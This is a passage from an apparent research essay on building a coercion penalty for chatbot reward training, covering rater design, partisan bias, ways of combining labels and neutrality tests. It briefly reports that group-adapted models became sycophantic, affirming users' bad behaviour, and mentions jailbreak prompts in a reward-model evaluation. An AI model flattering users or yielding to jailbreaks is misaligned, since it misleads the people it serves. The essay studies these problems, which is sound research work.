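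Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct judgment as the correct one, which makes sense for a system meant to reproduce human decisions. A coercion penalty is meant to correct such decisions, so the extra positive answers to factual questions may be useful. But a developer who uses factual questions shouldn't describe C as the share of people who think a measure is coercive, because the raters weren't asked whether it was.

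It is unclear whether factual questions would narrow a partisan gap. None of the four codes was political, and the people who watched the protest video gave partisan answers when asked whether a crowd was blocking pedestrians. The workers who read the codes reported fewer features once they knew what a "yes" would mean. Raters may likewise report fewer penalties if they know that reporting one will lower the chatbot's score for advice they like.

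The developer also has to combine the factual answers, and the rule for combining them is itself a definition of coercion. Suppose a measure is labeled coercive only if there is a penalty, the people affected didn't agree to the measure, the penalty is severe and they can't avoid it. A follower of Nozick and a follower of Wertheimer would both want to change that rule. Rater error would also cause it to miss cases. If raters answer each of the four questions correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, only 66% of the measures that meet every condition will be labeled coercive.

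### One definition or each rater's own?

A developer can give raters a definition to apply or ask what they personally think. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) named these approaches prescriptive and descriptive. To illustrate the difference, the researchers gave 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people, who labelled each post hateful or not. The table reports agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement.

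| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 74% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines on hate speech | 94% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 73% | 0.15 |

The last row suggests that a dictionary definition is unlikely to fix coercion labels. People who had only a short definition agreed no more than people who gave their own opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided their members, so the people with the definition were probably relying on their own views too. Guidelines for coercion would have to go through the difficult cases one by one, such as whether a lost school place is a penalty and whether buying land means accepting its zoning.

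That gives whoever writes the guidelines a great deal of power. Twenty raters can agree almost perfectly when applying a definition that half the country would reject, which would produce a high kappa. Röttger and colleagues see a compensating advantage in outsiders being able to read a written guideline and object to it. Outsiders can do this only if the developer publishes the guideline. Röttger and colleagues also expect guidelines to leave gaps, which raters fill with their own judgment.

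Asking raters for their personal views avoids choosing a definition of coercion but requires many more raters. Röttger and colleagues say that a representative picture takes dozens or even hundreds of raters for each item. They mention one project that collected toxicity ratings from 641 people but for only 15 texts. With 100 randomly chosen raters, an even split has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and with 50 from each faction, each faction's figure has a margin of about 14. Margins this wide make it hard to tell which side of a cut-off a close coercion score belongs on. Disagreement is also harder to interpret, because a rater who misread the question looks the same as one with an unusual opinion.

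A developer can use different approaches for different questions. Detailed guidelines suit the questions about penalties and ways out, where the aim is a consistent description. Asking for raters' personal views works better for the question of whether a measure is justified, because there the developer wants to know how opinions vary. This keeps most of the political disagreement in a label that is clearly marked as opinion, although the choice of guidelines still affects the other labels.

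### Hiding parties and sponsors

Names are the easiest political cues to remove, and there is direct evidence that they affect labels. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) asked ten coders to classify 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos. Each statement appeared with either a randomly chosen party's name or no name. Coders were 22 percentage points more likely to call a statement positive about immigration when it carried the Greens' name than when it had none. The name of the far-right Freedom Party made them less likely to do so, and the names of the two mainstream parties had no detectable effect.

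It may have been fair for those coders to consider the party's name. One statement was a promise of "a modern and objective immigration policy", which probably means something different coming from the Greens than from the Freedom Party. The results suggest that coders relied on party names mainly when a statement was ambiguous. Names are less informative when raters are judging coercion, because a $200 fine is the same whoever proposes it.

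AI graders also respond to party names. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated the experiment with four models from OpenAI and Meta. In the analysis closest to the human one, the Greens' name made a positive label 46 points more likely, about twice the effect on people. A simpler analysis of the same data gives 14 points, so it is unclear whether the models were more biased than people. Unlike the human coders, the models also reacted to the mainstream parties' names. These models are now old, so a developer would need to rerun the test on any current grader, which would cost little.

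A small drawback of removing names is that it can also remove information raters need. Whether pressure on an insurer is coercive depends partly on whether it comes from a regulator or a customer. Item writers can describe the official as "the state's chief financial regulator" and leave out her name and who appointed her.

The aim of a policy is much harder to hide, since raters can't judge a vaccine mandate or an abortion ban without knowing what it is about. A developer could replace "measles vaccine" with "a medical procedure", but some raters would then picture an injection and others an operation. If raters behave like the Austrian coders, they would also rely more on the remaining cues when the wording is vague, so removing too much could make the labels more partisan.

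Removing names and aims from the items raters see creates a problem later, when the reward model has to score real answers that are full of them. One possible solution is to have raters label the version without names, then attach that label to the original wording. The reward model would then have examples in which the names make no difference to the label. This is worth testing, since a model that already had its own associations with the names might keep them.

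### Mirrored cases, shown together

When a rule's aim can't be hidden, a developer can show raters rules with aims from both political sides. A rater might see the measles vaccine rule next to the flag rule, with the same length of exclusion and the same right of appeal. Anyone who calls only one of them coercive has to notice the difference and decide whether it matters.

Tannenbaum and colleagues recommend something like this for public debate about nudges. They cite earlier research in which side-by-side comparison helped people discount biasing information, but they didn't test it in any of their own four experiments. In their first study, participants read examples from both sides, each on a separate page, and still gave partisan ratings, which suggests that variety alone is not enough. If mirrored cases help, it is probably because raters compare them directly.

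Mirrored cases can also mislead the developer. A rater may judge compulsory measles vaccination and a compulsory salute differently because measles spreads, which is a good reason the developer may have failed to anticipate. Other raters will notice the consistency check and give matching answers to look fair. The developer could show some raters both cases and others only one to see how much the comparison changes the labels. Each pair also takes time to write and roughly doubles the reading, so mirrored cases are more practical for a few hundred contested policies than for a whole training set.

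### Whom to recruit

Röttger and colleagues advise recruiting people with varied backgrounds even when raters follow strict guidelines, since guidelines don't always remove bias. For coercion, an obvious choice is to recruit people with different political outlooks, not just different party affiliations. The nudge experiments found libertarian objections that a scale from liberal to conservative missed, so a developer should also ask raters how far they think governments should interfere in private choices. Views on penalties for unvaccinated workers seemed to vary with education, and views on zoning probably vary with home ownership.

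Splitting raters in two by party, attitude to government, education and home ownership gives 16 groups, and 20 raters in each would mean 320 people. It is probably more realistic to balance raters by party and attitude to government on every question, and by home ownership only on housing questions. The developer would still have to store raters' political views, which many people would rather not share. Some applicants may also misreport their views to get the work if one side is in short supply.

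A developer might also want to choose the most careful raters within each group. Mishra and colleagues propose measuring whether a rater's higher scores go with a higher chance that the item is a violation. The result depends on who decides what counts as a violation. If trained raters with guidelines decide, raters who agree with the guidelines score higher on the measure. If the other ordinary raters decide, those who agree with the majority score higher, and a thoughtful libertarian in a pool of non-libertarians could look careless.

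### Reasons, stated and inferred

Asking raters why they chose a label seems the natural way to tell whether it reflects a principle or a misunderstanding. A simple version is to have them tick the guideline they applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording this for each item, because otherwise the link between guidelines and labels is lost. If one rater ticks "threatens a fine" and another ticks "restricts medical choice", the developer can see that they applied different guidelines even though both labeled the item coercive.

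Longer explanations from raters are less useful than they look. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) points out that such explanations add a lot of work and that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Asking raters to tick the guidelines they used probably has some of the same weakness, since a rater can decide first and look for a suitable box afterwards.

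Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each rater's rules from the labels alone. They use AI models to tag each text with what it contains, such as a mention of weapons or a refusal by the chatbot. A simple program then looks for a short list of rules that reproduces one rater's labels, for instance "unsafe if the text mentions drugs and the chatbot complies". The tags are meant to be purely factual, so a difference between two raters' rules should reflect how they judge the same content.

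In a test with known answers, the researchers told one AI rater to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered the difference. On one set of conversations about drugs and weapons, the inferred rules matched between 71% and 83% of the labels that five AI models gave. The researchers then applied the method to 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. It turned up several sources of disagreement:

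- **Misunderstanding.** Some people marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply.
- **Unclear instructions.** Some thought it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject without refusing or correcting the user, and the instructions didn't cover this.
- **Differences between groups.** College-educated raters objected to a reply that suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice, while those with a high school education or less considered it safe.

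Each of these probably has a counterpart in coercion labels. A rater might mark a mild answer as coercive because the official had asked how to force parents to comply, and clearer instructions would fix that. Another rater might apply the rule "coercive if there is a fine and a vaccine" and ignore fines for anything else. The developer would then know that this rater's labels depend on the policy's aim.

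The method wouldn't show whether that rule came from party loyalty or from a sincere belief about bodily freedom. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that it identifies what people disagree about but not why, and that unclear wording and different values are often hard to separate. They compared people by age, sex, race and education, but not party. Each person in their data labelled all 350 conversations, so the method may do badly with raters who each label only a few dozen answers. Because its rules can only count towards "unsafe", it can't directly learn that consent makes a measure less coercive. A developer would have to add a tag such as "the people affected have not agreed".

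### Written principles for AI graders

Developers who use AI graders don't need to recruit raters, but AI models also disagree about vague wording. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which five open models judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 principles adapted from an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the 56, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a principle about recognising a right to equality and fair treatment, this happened in over 85%.

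The researchers told the models how to interpret a principle, for example by its literal words or by its purpose, much as courts do with statutes. This generally reduced disagreement on the five principles that had divided the models most, but for some principles only a few of the 12 instructions tested helped. So a developer can't assume that telling graders to "read this narrowly" will make them agree about coercion.

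Redrafting had a larger effect. He and colleagues used an AI model to rewrite five other principles so that a single grader would reach the same verdict whichever of the 12 interpretations it followed. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the verdicts match and 1 when they split evenly. One principle required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and its entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.03 when it became a rule not to promote or condone them. Entropy for a principle about respecting privacy, family and property rights fell from 0.35 to 0.10, which was still the highest of the five.

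Part of the improvement probably has little to do with moral questions. Most everyday conversations don't mention torture, and a soup recipe does nothing to oppose it, so a literal reader could say that the recipe breaks the original principle. The new wording avoids this problem and is easier to satisfy, since a chatbot can avoid condoning cruelty without opposing it. He and colleagues had seven people check the revisions and selected ones that most of the seven thought had kept the meaning, but the researchers acknowledge that consistent verdicts may still not match what the rule's author intended.

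A principle against recommending coercion already has the simpler negative form, so redrafting it would have to address the disputed cases. Specifying whether exclusion from school counts as coercion would probably make the graders agree about the vaccine mandate, either way.

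## How should divided labels be combined and used?

Even when raters understand the question and answer it carefully, the developer has to turn their answers into a penalty. Three invented cases show how the methods for doing this differ. The vaccine rule is called coercive by 20% of faction A and 80% of faction B, and the flag rule by 80% of A and 20% of B. The third case is advice to kidnap somebody, which 95% of each faction calls coercive. The table gives the coercion score, C, that each method produces from 70 raters in A and 30 in B.

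| Rule | How it sets C | Vaccine rule | Flag rule | Kidnapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if most raters say "coercive", otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Soft label | Share of all raters who say "coercive" | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Balanced jury | Average over equal numbers from A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Cautious use of a distribution | 1 if more than 1% of raters say "coercive" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
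| Worst-off group | The larger of the two factions' shares | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Cross-faction agreement | The smaller of the two factions' shares | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

### Majority vote and averages

Majority voting discards the minority's labels before training. Averaging keeps them, but a single reward model still has to put any two answers in one order, so when two groups want opposite things, it mostly follows the larger group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured this with two groups of simulated users. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted their choices 67% and 70% of the time. When one group was ten times as large, it predicted the majority's choices 72% of the time and the minority's 42%, which is worse than chance.

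Soft labels may do less to make a classifier accurate than to make it less confident where raters disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compares three classifiers trained on a dataset in which three people had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. One was trained on majority labels, one on soft labels, and one had a separate output for each of 106 raters, averaged at the end. All three were at least 80% accurate on posts where the raters had agreed, but only 55% to 58% accurate where they hadn't. Accuracy means little when raters disagree about the right answer, but the classifiers' confidence is still informative. On posts that divided raters between "hateful" and "offensive", the majority-vote classifier's average confidence in its mistakes was 71%, compared with 65% for the soft-label classifier and 50% for the one with separate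 outputs. Nobody has checked whether reward models behave the same way as these text classifiers.

The ordinary score, H, also implicitly applies a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to another one. The proof assumes unlimited data and equally frequent comparisons between all pairs.

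Suppose 60 raters rank a vaccine mandate first, evening clinics second and leaflets third, while 40 rank clinics first, leaflets second and the mandate third. The mandate beats each alternative 60–40, so its Borda count, averaged over the two comparisons, is 0.6. Clinics get 0.4 against the mandate and 1 against leaflets, so they average 0.7 and come first. Without the leaflets answer, the mandate would have won. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the score depends on which answers the developer generates for comparison.

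Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the 60 supporters of the mandate pretend to like clinics least, the score for clinics falls to 0.4 and the mandate wins. Yes-or-no coercion labels avoid the problem with the leaflets, but a developer who asked "which of these is more coercive?" would introduce that problem into C as well.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide openly whose labels count. The system learns to predict how each rater would label a new text. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system repeatedly draws juries that fit this description, averages the predicted labels within each jury and takes the median of those averages.

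Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. The moderators gave non-white jurors 2.9 times the representation they had in the original dataset, and the new juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision, which would be useful for labels about coercion. In the invented example, with λ at 0.5 and a voluntary alternative worth 0.8, a jury of six from each faction gives the vaccine rule a reward of 0.75, so the chatbot recommends the alternative. Replacing three B jurors with A jurors raises the rule's reward to 0.825, and the chatbot recommends the rule instead. An outsider who knew this could see that the recommendation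 depended on three of the twelve jurors.

A developer who doesn't want to choose between factions can try to make the labels represent the population. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compared training on an unweighted pool of raters with two alternatives, which were using a demographically representative panel and reweighting the whole pool's ratings. Both alternatives did better than the unweighted pool. But representing the population still gives the larger faction more influence, and demographic balance doesn't guarantee political balance.

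A jury's membership may affect its answer more than its voting rule does. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) simulated juries with the values of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules picked the same answer in seven of nine cases, but the answer varied between centuries. A dispute over coercion requires a mixed jury, where the choice of rule probably matters more.

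### Predicting a spread of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that a reward model should predict a range of scores for each answer. In the simpler of their two versions, the model gives answer a an average score μ(a) and a spread σ(a), and learns them from raters' choices through this formula:

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A large spread moves the probability towards one half, so the model can fit inconsistent choices by treating an answer as disputed.

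The researchers tested this on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, without including in the model's input which criterion each rater had used. The replies themselves explained 53% of the variation in the mixed data, compared with 89% and 77% in the two sets separately, so the method detected that information was missing. The researchers then scored each reply by the bottom 1% of its predicted range. With the other version of the method, this reduced the share of "jailbreak" prompts (attempts to trick a chatbot) for which the harmful reply scored higher to 13%, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

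The same caution would work badly for coercion. With yes-or-no labels, judging an answer by its most critical 1% of raters means applying the full penalty whenever more than 1% call it coercive, and this would penalize even jailing burglars. Raising the cut-off to 50% makes the rule a majority vote again. The predicted spread is still useful as a warning that raters disagree, but it doesn't show who is on each side. It is identical for the vaccine and flag rules, because a 38–62 split is as wide as a 62–38 one.

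### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues instead train the chatbot for whichever group it currently serves worst. They choose the way of answering, π, that maximises

min over groups u of F_u(π) − β × (distance from the starting model)

F_u(π) is the average reward that group u's own reward model gives the chatbot's answers. To find the groups, the method assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters, and repeats. It then trains the chatbot in small steps, each time raising the score of the worst-off group.

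On one pair of simulated groups, the resulting chatbot beat its untrained version 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A chatbot trained with a single reward model won 55% and 45% of the time when the two groups' labels were mixed ten to one, and 56% and 52% when they were mixed evenly. These figures come from 50 test questions, and GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the responses. In a smaller experiment, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones. A single review can easily satisfy both groups, whereas a school board can't satisfy both the people who want unvaccinated children excluded and the people who want them admitted.

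If a developer applied this to each answer separately, the faction that objects more would set the penalty, so either faction could impose a heavy one alone. Both school rules would have a reward of 0.6 and lose to the voluntary alternative. Chakraborty and colleagues take the minimum only after averaging over all questions, so a gain on flags could offset a faction's loss on vaccines. "Worst off" is also hard to define, because scores from separately trained reward models have no common zero. B could always seem content just because its model gives everything a high score.

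### Agreement across factions

The cross-faction rule penalises an answer only as far as both factions call it coercive:

penalty = λ × min(share in A, share in B)

Each school rule gets a penalty of 0.2λ whether A supplies 70% of the raters or 20%, and the kidnapping gets 0.95λ. With λ at 0.5, both school rules have a reward of 0.9 and beat the voluntary alternative, whereas a balanced jury would reject both. This method of combining labels treats the two school rules evenly, but it is permissive about contested force. It also doesn't change H, so if A supplied most of the raters for H, the vaccine rule could still score higher than the flag rule.

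When each faction has only a few raters, taking the smaller of the two factions' shares tends to give too low a number. If half of each faction calls a measure coercive and three raters from each faction label it, the smaller sample share averages 0.34 rather than 0.5, because the result always comes from whichever sample happened to be lower. It would be better to train one model to predict faction A's share and another to predict faction B's, and take the smaller prediction.

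*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses the same formula to choose policy statements, ranking each by its lowest level of agreement among groups defined by traits such as age, religion and party. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which selected principles for a chatbot from public votes, instead multiplies the groups' levels of agreement. Multiplying makes little difference with two factions, giving 0.16 for the school rules and 0.90 for the kidnapping. But if 95% of each of ten groups agree, the product is only 0.60, while the minimum is still 0.95.

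The largest working system of this kind is Community Notes, in which users of X write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, describe its model of the rating that user u gives to note n:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is the user's own generosity, f_u and f_n are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and i_n is the helpfulness that shared viewpoints can't explain. The basic rule publishes a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5. For coercion, i_n would measure how far raters of every outlook call an answer coercive. The system estimates viewpoints from the ratings, so a developer wouldn't have to ask raters about their party. It also avoids relying on fixed groups,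 whose membership can be unclear or change, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes.

X used a form of majority rule until February 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the months before and after X replaced that rule. After the change, users' ratings divided less cleanly into two camps, although a larger share of their interactions were negative (39%, up from 32%). Fewer notes received a verdict under the new rule. Independent judges rated later notes higher on average, but the difference could be due to chance. X had told users about the change in a banner, so they may have adapted to it, but other things about the platform were changing too.

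One scale of viewpoints may not be enough. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 213 million ratings and found a second division, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also didn't divide them on the second scale, but 11.7% of those that divided them most on it. Part of this gap may be because some of the unpublished notes were worse.

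Trust in institutions probably affects whether people consider vaccine mandates coercive. If the trusting half of each party says a mandate isn't coercive and the distrustful half says it is, the share calling it coercive is 0.5 in both parties. The cross-faction rule then applies a penalty of 0.5λ, as if the parties had reached a moderate consensus, even though trusting and distrustful people disagree completely.

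Cross-viewpoint rules can also miss good labels. In Truong and colleagues' simulations with realistically sparse ratings, the algorithm left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished even when every rater was honest. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, it published no helpful notes. The simple minimum changes more gradually. For example, if a fifth of A's raters refused to call any kidnapping coercive, A's share would fall from 0.95 to 0.76.

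Rewarding raters for matching the final verdict would probably make things worse. X's Community Notes has a "Rating Impact" score that rewards users for agreeing with a note's eventual outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) found that after X introduced the score, notes on controversial subjects were less likely than others to reach "Helpful" status.

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose using ratings from such a community to train language models to write better notes. This resembles a cross-faction reward, though the raters judge helpfulness rather than coercion.

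### Vetoes, shared injustice and missing people

Under the cross-faction rule, either faction can block a penalty on serious abuse by its own side. Suppose the parties split 89% to 34% on whether using the military against civilians is coercion, as they did on the label "political violence" in Kendrick and Schaffner's survey. The cross-faction score would be 0.34. With the invented values for H and λ, advice to send in soldiers would get a reward of 0.83 and beat a peaceful alternative at 0.8. With a balanced jury, the same advice would get 0.69, below the peaceful alternative.

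The developer could write a fixed list of protected cases, such as torture, forced labour and forced sterilisation, that get the full penalty whatever their labels. Both sides will want to add to it. An opponent of abortion bans and an opponent of vaccine mandates can each say that bodily integrity belongs on the list. The list would be harder for either side to capture if it were short, named methods rather than causes, were written before any particular dispute, and could be changed only with support from both sides. People could still argue over whether a given interrogation counts as torture.

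Another reply is to soften the veto by giving some weight to the more critical faction:

C = w × min(share in A, share in B) + (1 − w) × max(share in A, share in B)

Setting w to 1 gives the cross-faction rule, setting it to 0 gives the worst-off-group rule applied to each answer, and setting it to one half gives the balanced jury. At 0.75, the school rules keep a reward of 0.825, while the reward for the advice to send in soldiers falls to 0.76, so that advice loses. The developer still has to choose w, but w applies to both factions in the same way, and the developer can publish it.

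Neither reply helps much with an injustice that both factions accept and nobody thought to list. In 1927, a jury drawn equally from both American parties might well have approved of sterilising Carrie Buck. If it had, no way of combining the jurors' judgments would have changed the result.

The formula also leaves out people who belong to neither faction, including many libertarians, non-voters and foreigners. Adding them as a third group wouldn't help, because an extra group can't raise a minimum. If prisoners were added, for example, they could reduce the penalty for forced labour by denying that it is coercive, but they could never increase it. For affected people's labels to increase the penalty, the developer would have to let their share raise C by itself. Almost any law could then count as coercive, since most burglars would presumably call prison coercive. Giving affected people a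 limited weight seems reasonable, but the labels can't determine how large it should be.

Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting raters from the communities that hateful posts target, but warn that repeated exposure to slurs and threats can harm these raters. Asking former prisoners to label descriptions of forced labour would carry a similar risk.

### Describing the dispute, abstaining or adapting

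A developer could keep the penalty for cases where the factions agree and have the chatbot describe the disagreement where they don't. For the vaccine rule, the gap between the factions is 60 percentage points, so the chatbot could tell the town official that many people regard exclusion from school as coercion while many others see it as protecting classmates, and then give the evidence on mandates and clinics. For the kidnapping, the gap is zero and the ordinary penalty applies. The developer should also check for disagreement within factions, because the gap would be zero even if each faction were evenly split.

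*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) tested people's reactions to one-sided and balanced AI answers on 20 political issues. Approval averaged around 0.75 when an answer took a person's own side and below 0.5 when it took the opposite side, with balanced answers in between. A chatbot that describes the dispute therefore gets less approval from users who wanted support, and ordinary preference training would push it back towards taking their side. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) discusses a project by Chatham House and vTaiwan that mapped the variety of opinions because its organisers feared that stressing consensus would hide that variety. Such a map is useful to an official who wants to understand the town, but the chatbot can't work out from it what to write when she asks for a draft of the ordinance.

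Abstaining is simpler. The chatbot could decline to recommend either policy, or a company could send disputed answers to human reviewers, as Muhumuza and colleagues suggest for disputed posts. But few companies could afford a reviewer for every political conversation. Declining can also mislead when a dispute is mostly partisan. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, warns that rules based on agreement may neglect contentious claims that are verifiably true or false. A chatbot that refused to discuss vaccine mandates could withhold the evidence that measles vaccines work.

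A chatbot could also adapt to each user's outlook, telling one official that a mandate is coercive and another that it isn't. This may respect the officials' outlooks, but it leaves out those of the parents who would pay the fine.

Adapting a model to a group also has side effects. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used three methods to adapt four small open models to 13 groups of Americans, drawing on the groups' answers to Pew surveys. They then tested the models for sycophancy (excessive agreement with or flattery of the user) on questions that gave no hint of the user's identity.

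Direct preference optimisation, the most effective method, made the models match every group's opinions better. They had already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and the gap roughly doubled. On one measure of sycophancy, models adapted to Democrats became more likely to affirm people who described their own bad behaviour, while models adapted to Republicans became less likely to, by about the same amount. The Republican shift appeared in all four models and the Democratic one in three. On another measure, models adapted to Democrats abandoned fewer correct answers when a user challenged them. Because different measures of sycophancy moved in opposite directions, averaging them hid half or more of the change.

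Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of these shifts may reflect moral views the models learned rather than a tendency to please users. They trained each model only once per group and method, and they didn't test judgments of coercion. Still, a developer who adapts a chatbot's views on mandates should expect it to change in other ways and measure those changes separately for each group.

Adaptation could also make mistakes harder to notice. In the mathematical model by Tomašev and colleagues, how likely people are to use their assistant depends only on how closely its picture of their values matches their actual values. Users can therefore keep relying on an assistant that agrees with them after both have diverged from the values of the society around them, which the researchers call a trust trap. This result follows from an assumption of the model, not from observing real users, but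 the same could plausibly happen to an official whose chatbot always shares her view of what the town may force people to do.

### What would people agree to?

Contractualists think that the right principles are those that people with different interests would agree to under fair conditions. A chatbot trained this way would ask whether everyone affected by a mandate could accept it, so nobody would need to label the mandate coercive. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, express the ideal agreement as the arrangement x that maximises the product

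Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

Each Δu is one person's gain compared with nobody cooperating. The product favours even gains, since 3 × 3 is more than 1 × 5 although both pairs sum to 6. It makes sense only when nobody loses, because two losses would multiply to a positive number.

Suppose two groups of families in the town value three policies as follows.

| Policy | Parents who refuse the vaccine | Other families |
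|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0 | 0 |
| Evening clinics | 1 | 2 |
| Mandate | −2 | 5 |

Compared with no programme, the clinics benefit both groups, and the product of their gains is 2. The mandate would leave the refusing parents worse off, so they wouldn't agree to it. But if the town already has a mandate and the chatbot treats that as the starting point, the refusing parents would gain 3 from replacing it with clinics and the other families would lose 3, so the other families wouldn't agree and the mandate would stay.

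The dispute is now about the baseline. Levine and colleagues specify a non-cooperative baseline, but people can disagree about what it includes. One side will say that without cooperation nobody could make them vaccinate their children, and the other that nobody would have to admit unvaccinated children to a shared school. Levine and colleagues also require that an agreement be free from coercion, so anyone applying their definition must first decide what counts as coercion.

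The approach still has an advantage over a coercion label, because it involves finding out how much each policy matters to people and looking for one that both sides could accept. Levine and colleagues tested whether language models can reason this way. In the harder cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects, such as a property owner. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right, while models that followed rules did much worse. But the researchers wrote both the cases and the correct answers. They also chose situations in which everyone could gain, whereas political disputes about coercion usually involve someone who expects to lose.

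Levine and colleagues also give the example of a New Year's Eve party where every neighbour has agreed to noise after the legal limit, so an assistant could reasonably treat the ordinance as waived. A town of 40,000 can't get consent from everyone, but it could convene a citizens' assembly, which Levine and colleagues list as a form of actual bargaining. Its members might find a compromise that a simulation would miss. The members would still have to decide who counts as a party to the agreement. For an abortion ban, the result depends largely on whether someone bargains on behalf of the foetus.

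## How can one tell whether a coercion penalty favours a side?

A penalty can fall harder on one party's policies even if the developer recruits raters carefully, asks clear questions and combines the labels sensibly. Checking for this means comparing the penalties on each party's policies, and reasonable standards of neutrality can disagree about whether the same penalty is partisan.

### Three standards of neutrality

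A coercion penalty meets the same-rule standard if the developer applies one rule to every case, whoever proposed the policy. It meets the mirrored-case standard if mirrored cases receive equal penalties. For example, one party might want a $500 fine for landlords who refuse tenants on housing benefit, and the other a $500 fine for landlords who rent to people in the country illegally; the penalty should be the same for both proposals. It meets the equal-approval standard if each faction approves of the chatbot's advice at about the same rate.

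Suppose a developer flags every policy backed by a fine, and the chatbot recommends a voluntary alternative to anything flagged. The developer tests this rule on 20 proposals from party X and 20 from party Y. It flags 12 of X's proposals and 6 of Y's, because X proposes fines more often. Supporters of each party ask only about their own party's proposals. They approve of the advice 80% of the time when the chatbot recommends the proposal and 40% when it recommends the alternative.

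| Rule | Flagged from X | Flagged from Y | Approval among X's supporters | Approval among Y's supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every fine | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 56% | 68% |
| Flag nine proposals from each party | 9 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 62% | 62% |

Flagging every fine meets the same-rule standard and treats the two landlord fines alike, but it fails the approval standard. The developer can close the approval gap only by overlooking fines in three of X's proposals and flagging three of Y's that contain no fine.

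If fines are the right thing to count, Y's supporters have a good argument that 12 to 6 is fair, since a speed limit also falls mostly on people who drive fast. But Texas enforced its 2021 ban on most abortions after about six weeks through lawsuits by private citizens, not through fines or prosecutions. A developer who counted only government fines would miss that law but include a $50 penalty for plastic bags. The same-rule standard wouldn't reveal this problem, because a rule with general wording can have one-sided effects, like the law Anatole France described in 1894 that forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges.

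Equal approval does reflect such effects, but it also reflects other things, including how much each side trusts AI companies. Some evidence suggests that users' judgments of slant are more than partisan grievance. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias when popular models discussed contentious topics. But a Democrat who notices this bias may be happy with it, so a developer would have to ask people separately whether the advice is slanted and whether they approve of the advice.

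The mirrored-case standard is probably the best basis for a test. It doesn't depend on how many fines each party proposes, and a developer can't meet it just by pleasing people. But many policies have no mirrored case, so the developer should also publish how many of each party's proposals were flagged and let readers debate the numbers.

### A test a developer could run

The developer starts by writing several hundred mirrored pairs and keeping them out of the training data. People from both factions then check that the two halves of each pair match. They should compare only method and severity. If the developer asks whether the policies are equally justified, supporters of the measles vaccine rule will say that an outbreak justifies excluding a child and a flag ceremony doesn't, and the checkers will approve hardly any pairs. Even with the narrower question, they may mostly keep pairs that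 nobody feels strongly about, so it matters how many pairs each faction rejected and on which subjects.

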